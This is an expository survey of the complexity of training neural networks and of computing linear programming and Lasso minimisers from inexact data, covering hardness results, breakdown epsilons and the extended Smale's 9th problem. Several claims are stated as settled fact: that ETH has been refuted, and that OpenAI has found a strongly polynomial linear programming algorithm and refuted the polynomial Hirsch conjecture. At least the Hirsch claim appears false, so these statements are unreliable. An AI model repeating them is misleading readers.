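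Parameterised complexity studies whether an algorithm can avoid a power of m that rises with n. A running time of 2ⁿ·m would be manageable for n = 20 and m = 100, at about 10⁸ steps, while mⁿ would be 10⁴⁰. Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier proved that training a single ReLU to optimality is W[1]-hard when n is the parameter. No algorithm can therefore run in time f(n) times a fixed power of the input size, for any function f, unless the parameterised classes FPT and W[1] are equal. ETH implies that the classes differ, so its failure removes that support but doesn't show that they are the same. The same work also gave a sharper lower bound, under which trying all divisions is essentially optimal, but this bound relied directly on ETH and is now unproven.

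Keeping the number of inputs small doesn't by itself make training tractable. Froese and Hertrich later proved that optimally training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs if the number of hidden neurons can grow. Assuming P ≠ NP is therefore enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

Brand and colleagues looked for cases that remain tractable. Their paper, the full version of work first presented in 2023, gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks of constant size in which each hidden neuron feeds into at most one other neuron. Unlike the earlier method, it allows several hidden layers and several outputs. Its running time matches the lower bound for a single neuron, but that bound depended on ETH, so with ETH gone, the claim that the algorithm is essentially optimal in that case is no longer supported.

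An architecture that breaks the restriction on connections can be enlarged to meet it. One works backwards from the outputs and, wherever a hidden neuron feeds into several others, gives each of them its own copy of that neuron. Brand and colleagues show that every constant-size architecture can become a larger one that is trainable in polynomial time, has the same depth and can represent everything the original could. The copies can learn different weights, so the least achievable error may fall, but the original architecture may be unable to represent the trained network.

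Linear networks, where every node passes on its weighted sum, are easy to train when their layers are fully connected, because the problem reduces to a standard form of regression. The difficulty in training them comes from missing connections. Brand and colleagues give an algorithm that still finds optimal weights in polynomial time if it is given what they call an untangling. In an untangling, some of the nodes form connected blocks, one for each input and output, and the links between blocks match which inputs can reach which outputs. If the number of hidden neurons is constant, a linear-time procedure finds an untangling or establishes that there is none.

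Another way to limit the problem is to fix the whole family of models before any data arrive. In *How (and when) can you fit examples to logic-based hypothesis classes*, Benedikt and Mansutti (2026) consider yes-or-no classifiers defined by a fixed formula with adjustable real parameters. One example is the class of rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Moving a side changes the classification only when it crosses a data point, so with m points a program needs to try only about m⁴ rectangles to minimise the number of errors. Benedikt and Mansutti prove that for any fixed formula built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some choice of parameters makes at most a given number of errors.

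A ReLU classifier with a fixed architecture is one such formula. The theorem does not contradict Blum and Rivest, because their network has only three nodes but an unlimited number of inputs, and each additional input changes the formula. The exponent of m can also be very large for a network with many weights, so the theorem is of little use for networks of realistic size.

### Counting arithmetic in bits

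Computers store weights with finitely many digits, so a theorem about exact real weights may exaggerate or miss part of the difficulty. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) ask instead whether rational weights whose length in bits is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the problem can achieve a loss of at most γ. Each operation takes as many steps as the digits of its numbers require.

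For networks of constant depth, this change puts training back in NP, because a program can compute the loss from the proposed weights and compare it with γ. For deep networks, whether training is in NP depends on the activation function, which each node applies to its weighted sum.

Take the activation x². A few such nodes can multiply two numbers, because

½((x + y)² − x² − y²) = xy.

If each layer of a network squares its input, sixty layers turn 2 into a number with more than 10¹⁸ binary digits. This number is easy to describe, as a 1 followed by zeros, but a network that mixes multiplication with addition and subtraction can produce digits with no evident pattern. Finding a chosen digit of such a network's output is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than just deciding whether one exists.

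Doron-Arad and Mossel build such a calculation into a network and add training examples that force the weights to take the intended values. Deciding whether a low loss is possible then requires finding the chosen digit. They conclude that training deep networks is #P-hard for any polynomial activation of degree at least 2 with rational coefficients, if some nodes may also use the identity function. The problem stays hard even at coarse accuracy, when the lowest possible loss is guaranteed to be either at most a or at least b, for fixed numbers a < b. It also stays hard when every intermediate value is kept below a constant, because the information can be stored in the digits after the point.

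The #P-hardness itself is unconditional. If the problem were in NP, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of ever larger classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level. Few complexity theorists expect this collapse, and the refutation of ETH has no bearing on it. A more serious reservation is that the loss function extracts one digit from a huge number, unlike any loss people use in training. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ) for a label y and an output ŷ, Doron-Arad and Mossel obtain a somewhat weaker result, based on the difficulty of finding a number's sign.

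They also consider computing the gradient at given weights, which involves no search for good weights. For polynomial activations and the ordinary squared loss, finding a chosen digit of one coordinate is #P-hard. Fast randomised algorithms cannot compute even the coordinate's sign, which determines whether gradient descent should raise or lower that weight, if two assumptions hold. The first is that such algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems, and the second is a conjecture in algebraic complexity about computing radicals of polynomials.

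ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations avoid this growth. Each layer multiplies a value by a weight of limited length, which adds digits rather than doubling their number. Training a deep ReLU network is therefore NP-complete in the bit model, and a program can compute the exact gradient in polynomial time.

Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that the contrast may help explain why piecewise-linear activations are attractive. This is a weak explanation of practice, because software rounds the output of every activation to a fixed number of bits. They show that with this rounding, the loss and gradient can be computed in polynomial time for smooth activations too. The complexity for exact versions of common smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, remains unclassified.

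### Finding the smallest network

Lee (2026) proves in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that finding the minimum number of hidden neurons needed to approximate a known function is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The function is given as another ReLU network with rational weights, rather than as a set of examples. The approximating network must stay within a given tolerance of this function in the Lᵖ norm, the p-th root of the integral of |difference|ᵖ over the whole input space. The theorem assumes P ≠ NP and holds for every finite p ≥ 1 and any fixed numbers of inputs and outputs.

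Lee translates a 3SAT formula into a target function. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the constant function 0 is within the tolerance, so no hidden neurons are needed. If it is satisfiable, the target is too far from 0, and the network needs at least d + 2 hidden neurons for d inputs. It needs this many because its output must be nonzero somewhere but have a finite Lᵖ norm, so the output must be confined to a limited region or at least die away. In the plane, for example, three neurons in the first layer can mark the sides of a triangle and one in the second layer can combine them, for a total of four.

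The jump from 0 to d + 2 also rules out approximating the minimum within any factor. Lee presents the theorem as a justification for heuristic methods of designing networks, but it is less informative about design than this suggests, because the hard part is deciding whether the given target is nearly zero, which is a question about understanding an existing network. If the answer were already known, the reduction would give no evidence that counting the neurons needed is difficult.

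### Proper and improper learning

A proper learning algorithm must return a model of a prescribed form, such as a sum of k ReLUs, while an improper one may return any program that predicts nearly as well as the best model of that form. The NP-hardness results above concern proper learning, and improper learning can be easy even when proper learning of the same kind of model is hard.

The standard example, which Zhao places next to the results on neural networks, comes from logic. Consider rules such as

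(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f),

with three groups joined by "or". Finding a rule of this form that agrees with given data is NP-hard. But expanding the brackets turns the rule into a list of conditions joined by "and", each with three parts: (a or c or e) and (a or c or f), and so on. With n variables there are only about (2n)³ possible conditions. A program can start with all of them and delete each one that some positive example violates. The conditions of the true rule never disappear, so those that remain still reject every negative example. The program has found an accurate rule quickly because it was allowed to write a longer one.

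Exact fitting also becomes easy for neural networks when the number of hidden nodes can grow with the number of examples. Given m examples with distinct inputs, a program can choose a direction along which no two inputs coincide, sort the examples along it, and connect their labels with straight segments. Each new slope requires one ReLU, so a network with m − 1 hidden ReLUs, each with its own bias, fits the data exactly. The program can compute the weights directly, without any search. Blum and Rivest's problem is hard because it allows only two hidden nodes, however many examples there are. Fitting the data this way doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs, and in practice gradient descent finds good fits for wide networks without using this construction.

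Goel and colleagues believed they had the first proof of a gap between proper and improper learning of a single ReLU. Earlier work with Varun Kanade and Justin Thaler had given an improper algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(1/ε))·poly(n), even when no ReLU fits the data perfectly. For ε = 0.01, its exponent is proportional to 100, compared with 10,000 for the proper algorithm. The proof that no proper algorithm can do as well relied on the densest-subgraph hypothesis, so the known algorithms still differ in speed, but nobody has shown that this gap is necessary.

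Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that the usual kinds of reduction cannot prove improper learning hard from P ≠ NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. An NP-hardness proof encodes the answer to a problem in the form of the model, but an improper algorithm can output a model of a different form, which need not reveal the answer. Researchers therefore assume instead that certain problems, many of them from cryptography, are hard on average.

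### Cryptographic hardness

In a public-key encryption system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used such systems to prove a theorem about the difficulty of learning. An attacker can make as many correct training examples as they want by encrypting random bits with the public key, then using the encrypted messages as inputs and the original bits as labels. A learning algorithm that predicted the bits behind new messages noticeably better than chance would break the encryption, whatever kind of model it returned.

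This limits the learning of neural networks only if a small network can carry out the decryption. Kearns and Valiant showed that networks of threshold nodes with a constant number of layers can do so for certain encryption systems. If those systems are secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function that such networks compute, even if it may return a much larger network. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov later proved a similar result for a simpler architecture, in which the output is 1 only if all the hidden threshold nodes output 1. Blum and Rivest's proof uses the same arrangement, but here the number of hidden nodes grows as a small power of the number of inputs. Klivans and Sherstov assume that it is hard to solve certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

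The accuracy required in these theorems is low, since even a small advantage over guessing would break the encryption. It is measured on new inputs, so memorising the training set does not help. For ReLU networks, Goel and colleagues cite a result by Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir, who used other average-case assumptions to show that improper learning is hard once the number of hidden units is not bounded by a constant. Even a single ReLU is probably hard to learn improperly if w·x can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. A fast algorithm for that case would also learn sparse parities from noisy data, which researchers believe is intractable.

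These assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, no public-key system would be secure, but a particular system can fail even if P and NP differ, so each theorem depends on its own assumption. Kearns and Valiant relied on problems such as factoring large numbers, which Peter Shor's algorithm solves in polynomial time on a quantum computer, so their theorem places no limit on quantum learning algorithms. The refutation of ETH does not by itself break any of these systems, because it provides no polynomial-time attack.

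The hard training sets consist of encrypted messages, which cryptographers design to look random to anyone without the key. Photographs and ordinary text, by contrast, contain many regularities that an algorithm can exploit.

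## Why can some minimisers not be computed beyond a fixed accuracy?

For some classes of data, no algorithm can compute the minimisers of linear programming, basis pursuit or Lasso beyond a certain digit, because the input is inexact. A program has to stop reading the input at some point, and the right answer may depend on a digit it has not read. These problems do not require the search through a huge number of combinations that makes fitting a small ReLU network hard.

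### Inexact input

Bastounis and colleagues model the data as an oracle, a source that the algorithm can query repeatedly. Query k returns every entry of A and y with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, so query 10 gives about three decimal places and query 20 about six. The oracle may return any values within this tolerance, and the algorithm must work for all of them. The time a query takes grows only polynomially with k.

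This model makes the algorithm's task easier than it is in practice, where measurements have a fixed error. Here the algorithm can always get a more accurate value, and it may do exact arithmetic on the values it receives. The results cover both Turing machines and Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machines, which are idealised computers that hold a real number with infinitely many digits in one memory cell and add, multiply or compare two such numbers in a single step.

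### Two weights and an unreadable sign

The two-weight example from the beginning shows what goes wrong. The problem is to

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0,

where d is a small number that may now be positive, negative or zero. The constraint gives x₁ = 1 − (1 − d)x₂, so the sum to minimise is

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + d·x₂.

If d is positive, raising x₂ above 0 increases the sum, so the minimiser is (1, 0). If d is negative, x₂ should be as large as the constraint allows, so the minimiser is (0, 1/(1 − d)), which is about (0, 0.999) for d = −0.001. If d = 0, the sum is 1 everywhere on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so every point of the segment is a minimiser.

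Suppose an algorithm halts on all these inputs. When d = 0 and the oracle always returns 1 for the coefficient 1 − d, the algorithm halts after finitely many queries. Let k be the highest query it makes.

If d is instead 2⁻ᵏ or −2⁻ᵏ, 1 is still an acceptable reply to every query up to k. The algorithm can therefore receive the same replies as before, in which case it prints the same point for both problems. But one minimiser is (1, 0) and the other is almost (0, 1), about 1.414 away. No point is closer than half that distance to both, so the algorithm has an error of at least about 0.707 on one of the two problems. This bound approaches 1/√2 as d approaches zero.

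A program that reads no input and always prints (½, ½) has an error of at most 1/√2 for every d between −0.1 and 0.1, and no program can guarantee a smaller error. More computing power doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the number of computing steps or involve P or NP.

A fixed oracle that does not adapt to the algorithm is enough. It answers query k with 1 if |d| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ, and otherwise with 1 − d rounded to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Both signs of d must be possible, because if d is always positive, a program that prints (1, 0) is always right. Even so, commercial solvers get some cases with positive d wrong.

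Unlike the minimiser, which jumps, the smallest possible sum changes gradually with d, so a program can compute it to any accuracy. It equals 1 for d ≥ 0 and 1/(1 − d) for d < 0.

Lasso's minimiser jumps in the same way. With the penalty λ = 0.1, it is (0.95, 0) for small positive d and close to (0, 0.95) for small negative d, and the unavoidable error is about 0.67. The jump depends on the ℓ1 norm, which gives the two corners almost the same value. The minimiser of x₁² + x₂² under the same constraint would stay near (½, ½) for all small d, and a program could compute it to any accuracy.

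### The strong and the weak breakdown epsilon

For any class of inputs, the strong breakdown epsilon is the largest error that no algorithm can avoid:

ε_strong = sup{ε ≥ 0 : for every algorithm, some input gives an error greater than ε}.

Here sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound of a set of numbers. In the two-weight example, ε_strong = 1/√2.

The weak breakdown epsilon also takes into account how much of the data an algorithm has to read:

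ε_weak = sup{ε ≥ 0 : for every algorithm and every M, some input gives an error greater than ε or makes the algorithm read more than M digits}.

ε_strong and ε_weak differ if we remove the case d = 0 from the example. A program can then query until the reply to some query k differs from 1 by more than 2⁻ᵏ, which always happens eventually because d is never zero. That reply determines the sign of d, so the program can compute the minimiser to any accuracy, and ε_strong drops to 0. But no single limit on the reading time works for the whole class. An algorithm that never goes beyond query M can receive only 1s for both d = 2⁻ᴹ and d = −2⁻ᴹ, so the earlier argument applies and ε_weak is still 1/√2.

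No algorithm succeeds on the whole class when the error tolerance is below ε_strong. Between ε_strong and ε_weak, some algorithm succeeds, but the number of digits it needs has no upper limit. Above ε_weak, a bounded number of digits is enough.

In these definitions, Bastounis and colleagues use general algorithms, which are rules whose output depends only on the finitely many values they have read. A general algorithm may do anything with those values, including things no machine can do, so an impossibility proof for general algorithms applies to every reasonable kind of computer. For the same reason, an error tolerance above ε_weak does not guarantee that a fast program exists, or even that any program does, so results about running time need separate proofs.

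### Moving the threshold to any digit

In the example, even the first digit is out of reach. Replacing the 1 on the right-hand side by a smaller number r moves the threshold:

x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = r.

Both minimisers and the unavoidable error shrink by the factor r, so the error becomes about 0.707r. For r = 0.01, the error is about 0.00707, so two correct digits (an error of at most 0.01) are possible but three are not. In general, setting r = 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ makes K − 1 correct digits possible but K impossible.

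Two such pairs of weights are enough to produce three levels of difficulty at once. For K = 3, the problem is to minimise x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, with no negative weights, subject to

x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = 0.01
x₃ + (1 − e)x₄ = 0.1,

where d and e lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and only d may be zero.

- Three digits are impossible, because the first pair alone causes an error of about 0.007 on some inputs.
- Two digits are possible. A program prints (0.005, 0.005) for the first pair, then reads digits until it knows the sign of e and computes the second pair accurately. The total error stays below 0.01. The closer e is to zero, the longer this takes, and a program that guesses too early risks an error of 0.07.
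- One digit takes no reading at all. The answer (0.005, 0.005, 0.05, 0.05) is always within about 0.071 of a minimiser.

The digits here measure absolute error, which makes the example less impressive than it sounds. The unavoidable error in the first pair is 71 per cent of the solution's size for every r. The third decimal place is unattainable only because the weights are about 0.01.

The published theorem has a related gap, which Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge in a remark. The largest entry of A is always 1, but y has no lower bound that holds across the whole class. They call this a minor deficiency of their construction and say a more involved construction would easily remove it. They left that version out because it would make the proof much more technical without adding anything to the theory.

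The small example supports them. Add a third weight z, include it in the sum to minimise, and replace the constraint by two equations:

x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ + z = 1.01
z = 1.

Every entry on the right-hand side is now at least 1 and the solution has length about 1, but x₁ and x₂ still have to satisfy the old constraint with r = 0.01, so the unavoidable error is still 0.00707. The barrier therefore does not depend on y being small, though this example does not repair the full theorem, which has to meet several other conditions at the same time.

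### The extended Smale's 9th theorem

The ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of mathematical problems for the twenty-first century is to find a polynomial-time algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities Ax ≥ y has a solution and finds one if it does. In the same list, Smale called for models of computation that accept approximate inputs and allow rounding. Bastounis and colleagues combine the two in the extended Smale's 9th problem, which also covers basis pursuit and Lasso.

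The main theorem holds for linear programming, basis pursuit with a noise level between 0 and 1, and both forms of Lasso, with a penalty λ of at most 1/3 or a cap τ between 1/2 and 2. It applies to error measured in any ℓp norm. For each of these problems and each whole number K greater than 2, there is a class of solvable inputs with the following properties.

| Accuracy | Algorithms without random choices | Algorithms with random choices |
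|---|---|---|
| K digits | Impossible | No success probability above ½ on all inputs; if the algorithm may run forever, 2/3 is possible but nothing higher |
| K − 1 digits | Possible, but every time limit is too short for some input | For every time limit and every p < ½, some input gives a probability above p of failing or running over time |
| K − 2 digits | Possible in polynomial time | Possible in polynomial time |

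Polynomial time here means time polynomial in the number of data entries, n = m + mN, for m equations and N unknowns. The algorithm for K − 2 digits also reads very few digits from each entry, at most a polynomial in log n.

The class contains problems of every size with at least four equations and more unknowns than equations. Statements about polynomial time need this range of sizes, but the impossibility does not depend on large problems. Without the K − 2 result, it can be shown using only problems with four equations in five unknowns. If only the impossibility of computing K digits matters, K can be 1. The impossibility results also apply to semidefinite programming, where the unknown is a matrix, because every linear program can be written as a semidefinite program.

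The strong breakdown epsilon is above 10⁻ᴷ and the weak breakdown epsilon is above 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾. Unlike the thresholds in ordinary hardness of approximation, both concern the distance to a minimiser, and neither depends on P ≠ NP.

The theorem shows that for each K, some class of inputs has its barrier at the Kth digit. It doesn't follow that every class of linear programs has a barrier, or that a practitioner's data belong to a class that has one.

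### Why one half and two thirds

Random choices help a little. In the two-weight example, a program can toss a coin and print (1, 0) for heads and (0, 1) for tails. For every d between −0.1 and 0.1, its answer has one correct digit with probability at least ½.

No program that is certain to halt can guarantee any fixed success probability above ½ on all inputs. When such a program runs at d = 0 with the oracle that returns only 1s, there is some k for which it almost certainly stops without going beyond query k. Its answers therefore have almost the same distribution for d = 2⁻ᵏ and d = −2⁻ᵏ. No single answer has a correct digit for both, so the two success probabilities add up to at most about 1, and one of them is at most about ½.

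A program that may run forever can reach 2/3. With equal probability, it does one of three things:

- print (1, 0);
- print (0, 1);
- read digits until the sign of d is clear, then print the right answer.

The success probability is 2/3 whether or not d is zero. If d is nonzero, careful reading and one of the two guesses succeed. If d is zero, both guesses succeed, but careful reading never ends.

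No program can succeed with probability greater than 2/3 on every input. Let q be the probability that a program never halts at d = 0. Its success probability there is at most 1 − q. For a tiny positive and a tiny negative d, the runs that would have halted at d = 0 give the same answers for both signs, so they are right for at most one. The other runs may be right for both. The success probabilities for these two inputs therefore add up to at most (1 − q) + 2q = 1 + q, again ignoring a tiny amount. The three success probabilities add up to at most 2, so at least one is no more than 2/3.

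The extra success has a drawback, because a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether the run is slow or endless. A separate theorem in the same work shows that a program also cannot, in general, determine which of its finished answers are wrong.

### Well-conditioned inputs fail too

Numerical analysts often blame inaccurate answers on ill-conditioned data, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the solution. One might therefore expect the hard inputs to have enormous condition numbers. Bastounis and colleagues show that the impossibility of K digits and the unbounded time for K − 1 digits hold even if three common condition numbers are small:

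- The condition number of AA* is at most 3.2. (A* is the transpose of A for real data.) It is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which AA* stretches a vector, and a low value means that the equations are far from redundant.
- The feasibility condition number is at most 4. It is the size of the input divided by its distance from the nearest input that has no solution.
- The condition number of the solution map is at most 179. It compares the movement of the solution with the size of a change in the input, as the change shrinks to zero.

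The entries of y are also at most 2 in absolute value.

The bound of 179 is consistent with a jump of 1.41 in the solution, as the two-weight example shows. At d = 0.001, any change in d smaller than 0.001 leaves the minimiser at (1, 0), so the ratio is 0. At d = −0.001, the minimiser moves slightly less than d does. At d = 0, every point of the segment is a minimiser, and the definition uses the distance from the new minimiser to the nearest of these points, which is smaller than the change in d. The condition number of the solution map is therefore at most 1 for the whole family. It measures the effect of arbitrarily small changes at each input separately, but the algorithm fails because it must stop at some finite accuracy, which is too coarse for some inputs.

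Another condition number does reflect the problem. It is the size of the input divided by the distance to the nearest input with several minimisers. In the example that distance is |d|, so the condition number grows without limit as d approaches zero. If |d| were guaranteed to be at least 0.001, query 10 would determine the sign of d. The theorem bounds three other condition numbers but not this one, so "well-conditioned" refers only to those three.

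A promise about the distance d is an assumption about the data. A program that tried to check whether d is nonzero would face the original difficulty, because it would read forever if d = 0. The distance also doesn't always predict whether the minimisers can be computed. Bastounis and colleagues describe inputs for which this condition number is infinite but special properties of A allow the minimisers to be found in polynomial time.

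### How many limits does a problem need?

Some non-computable problems are harder than others. For the two-weight problem, with d = 0 included, a simple program prints points that approach a minimiser for every d. At stage n the program makes query n and receives a value a for the coefficient 1 − d. If a is greater than 1 + 2⁻ⁿ, then d must be negative, and the program prints (0, 1/a). Otherwise it prints (1, 0). If d is negative but tiny, the program may print (1, 0) a million times before it switches, so nobody watching a long run of (1, 0) can tell whether it will switch later.

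The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) measures this kind of difficulty by the smallest number of successive limits needed to solve a problem. The SCI is 0 if an algorithm gives the exact solution after finitely many steps, and 1 if the solution can only be reached as the limit of the outputs of a sequence of algorithms. Some problems about infinite-dimensional operators need two or more nested limits. Bastounis and colleagues call this arrangement a tower of algorithms, and its height is the number of limits.

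The resulting hierarchy also distinguishes problems by whether an algorithm can guarantee a bound on its error. A problem belongs to the class Δ₁ if an algorithm can take any n and return an answer within 2⁻ⁿ of a solution. For inexact input and actual machines, this is Turing's notion of computability. The larger class Δ₂ contains all problems that need at most one limit, whether or not the error can be bounded. The two-weight problem is in Δ₂ but not in Δ₁.

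For yes-or-no questions there is an intermediate class, Σ₁, in which a sequence of algorithms converges to the right answer and any "yes" along the way is final. The question of whether d differs from zero belongs to Σ₁, because a program can confirm a difference once it detects one, but the question of whether d equals zero does not.

### Kepler's conjecture

This distinction matters for the proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales led the computer-assisted proof, which took nearly two decades. It relies on more than fifty thousand linear programming questions whose data are themselves the results of approximate calculations. Each question is whether some x ≥ 0 with Ax = y has an objective value that, truncated to six decimal places, is at most M.

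Bastounis and colleagues prove that such questions are undecidable in general. For a cut-off after K digits, there is a class of inputs on which no randomised algorithm can answer correctly with probability greater than 1/2, even if it is allowed to run forever. The questions are also not in Σ₁, so a program might never confirm a true "yes". With a cut-off one digit earlier, they can become decidable in unbounded time, and with a cut-off two digits earlier, in polynomial time, apart from exceptions when certain digits of M are 9.

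Hales's proof succeeded because its questions were easier than the general ones. In every case, some solution had a cost strictly below M. A program can verify a strict inequality once it has read enough digits, but a cost exactly equal to M could keep it reading forever. Bastounis and colleagues add that these particular questions could also be solved quickly. The theorem does not undermine the proof, but it means nobody could have known in advance, from the type of question alone, that the calculations would finish.

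### Smale's 9th problem for exact real numbers

OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming now gives a positive answer to the original version of Smale's problem. Végh (2020), in *Layered-Least-Squares Interior Point Methods*, listed the search for such an algorithm as Smale's ninth question, and Natura (2026) noted in February that finding one would resolve the problem.

Natura's own result had come close to a strongly polynomial algorithm in one respect. The solutions of a linear program form a polyhedron, and Natura proved that a short path joins any two corners if steps can follow not only edges but also certain other directions, called circuits. For m equations, the number of steps is at most proportional to m² log m. An efficient way to choose those steps would have given a strongly polynomial algorithm. Paths along edges alone would not have been enough, because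 the shortest can be longer than any polynomial bound, as OpenAI showed by refuting the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

A fast algorithm for all real inputs is compatible with a theorem that no algorithm can find K digits, because the two results rest on different assumptions about what a program can do with its input.

| Data | Comparing two numbers | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | Always possible, in time that grows with their length | Exact solution, in time polynomial in n and the number of digits L |
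| Exact real numbers | Always possible, in one step | Exact solution, in a number of steps polynomial in n |
| Numbers readable to any finite accuracy | Possible only if they differ | For some classes of data, no algorithm can guarantee K digits |

With exact access to the coefficient 1 − d, a program solves the two-weight problem with one comparison and at most one division. If 1 − d ≤ 1, it prints (1, 0), and otherwise it prints (0, 1/(1 − d)). With inexact input, a program cannot determine whether 1 − d ≤ 1 when the two sides are equal. The impossibility theorem applies even to BSS machines, which compare real numbers in one step, because they too receive only approximations.

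The time needed for K − 1 digits is unbounded, and a similar problem arises with exact fractions. Writing d = 2⁻ᴹ takes about M binary digits, so Khachiyan's bound on the running time increases with M. Huiberts explains that longer numbers can make the ellipsoid method carry out more operations and also make each one slower. The new algorithm's number of operations doesn't grow with the length of the numbers, but each operation still gets slower. The algorithm still has to distinguish 1 − 2⁻ᴹ from 1, which counts as a single operation however large M is.

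### Are real data not always rational?

A computer stores every number as a fraction with finitely many digits. Khachiyan's method finds an exact minimiser for such data in polynomial time, so one can object that the barrier does not apply to real computers.

This objection is correct when the stored numbers are the exact data of the problem. For example, the pixels of a digital image are often whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the task is to solve a linear program with those numbers as its data, an algorithm can read them in full and no breakdown epsilon applies. The barrier disappears because the algorithm can detect where the digits end. Rational data alone are not enough, because all the hard inputs in the two-weight argument, such as d = 2⁻ᵏ, are rational.

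Often, however, the stored numbers only approximate the intended ones. A matrix in medical imaging, for example, may come from the discrete cosine transform, whose entries are mostly irrational. Rounding can also change which points are minimisers. The usual double-precision format has about 16 significant digits, so it stores 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ as 1. If this is the coefficient of x₂ in the two-weight problem, the true minimiser is almost exactly (0, 1), but in the stored problem both coefficients are 1 and every point of the segment is a minimiser. An exact solver may therefore return (1, 0), which solves the stored problem but is about 1.41 away from the true minimiser.

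In such cases, exact arithmetic moves the error from the solver to the data without reducing it. An algorithm can still guarantee the accuracy of the minimiser for the stored numbers, but the theorem limits the accuracy it can guarantee for the minimiser of the exact quantities those numbers approximate. The situation is worse for measured data, because the theorem assumes an oracle that supplies the data to any requested precision, and no such oracle exists for measurements.

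### Is this just discontinuity?

The two-weight argument may be familiar from computable analysis, the theory of computing with real numbers through approximations. In that field every computable function is continuous, because a program must give an approximate answer after reading finitely many digits, and all nearby inputs share those digits. The minimiser jumps at d = 0, so it cannot be computable. The continuity requirement does not apply to programs that can compare real numbers exactly. Sorg (2026), in *Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index*, describes this difference between the two kinds of program as a classical example of how the form of the input changes what is computable.

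Sorg also connects the SCI to Weihrauch reducibility, an older way of classifying non-computable problems. One problem reduces to another if a program can translate its input into an input for the other problem, obtain one solution, and translate that into a solution of the original. Sorg then counts how many nested limit operations a problem needs if everything else must be computable. The two-weight problem needs one, since a program can compute every stage of the sequence described above.

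The two classifications can disagree completely. Sorg gives yes-or-no problems whose SCI is 0 for general algorithms, although no finite number of limit operations makes them computable. This is possible because a general algorithm may do anything with the values it has read. Sorg concludes that a statement about a problem's SCI is meaningful only if one also specifies how the input arrives and what the algorithm may do with it.

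This criticism does not weaken the extended Smale's 9th theorem. A permissive definition of an algorithm makes the impossibility results stronger, because if no general algorithm can solve a problem, no actual algorithm can either. Where computation is possible, Bastounis and colleagues prove it by constructing Turing and BSS machines. They also show that the impossibility remains when a program must be able to generate the sequence of approximations to the input, so uncomputable numbers are not its only cause.

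The objection is right about the core of the proof. The jump in the minimiser is enough to show that no program computes it to every accuracy, and the unavoidable error is half the size of the jump. The harder part was to build one class of well-conditioned inputs, with problems of every size, on which no program can compute K digits but K − 2 digits can be computed in polynomial time.

Discontinuity also doesn't explain the middle level. If d = 0 is excluded, the solution of the two-weight problem is a continuous function of d, and a program can compute it to any accuracy, so the problem is solved by the usual standard of computable analysis. But for every time limit, there is a d so close to zero that the program cannot guarantee even one digit within that limit.

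## Can a neural network exist that no training algorithm can compute?

For some problems, accurate neural networks exist but no algorithm can find them from the training data, however long it runs. This is consistent with the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but not that an algorithm can find its weights. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that such problems exist in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, by extending the barrier for computing a single minimiser of basis pursuit or Lasso to computing a network that outputs minimisers.

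### Recovering an image from too few measurements

Colbrook and colleagues study an inverse problem: given measurements

y = Ax + e,

recover x. The unknown x has N entries, such as the pixels of an image. The m × N matrix A describes the scanner, and e is noise. There are fewer measurements than unknowns (m < N), often because scanning takes time and money, so infinitely many images agree with the data.

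A common way to choose among the solutions is to look for a sparse one. Colbrook and colleagues consider basis pursuit with a noise allowance, Lasso, and square-root Lasso, which minimises λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂, without squaring the misfit. The network receives y and should output a minimiser. In the lecture slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook explains that these problems are well understood and have simpler solutions than the inverse problem, which makes an impossibility result about them stronger. However, the result concerns minimisers, and a network can come close to the true image without finding one.

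### Why the network exists

The two-weight example shows how a network can exist and still be out of reach. Let A = (1, 1 − d) and allow a noise level of 0.1. The problem is to

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to |x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ − y| ≤ 0.1.

If d is small and positive, the minimiser is (s, 0), where

s = max(0, y − 0.1) − max(0, −y − 0.1).

This is the measurement moved towards zero by 0.1, and two ReLUs compute it exactly. If d is small and negative, the minimiser is (0, s/(1 − d)), which the same two ReLUs compute with different output weights. A perfect network therefore exists for every d, and a small change in y changes its output only slightly. But a training algorithm needs the sign of d to decide which network to return.

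The general existence theorem concerns a matrix A and a finite set S of sample measurements y₁, …, y_R. For any collection of such pairs (A, S), there is a mapping that takes the training data for each pair to a network that outputs an exact minimiser for every measurement in S. Such a network exists because one can pick a minimiser for each of the R samples and build a network that passes through those R points. The theorem does not cover measurements outside S.

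The mapping may use all of the infinitely many pieces of training data at once, but an algorithm has to stop after reading finitely many of them.

### What the training data contain

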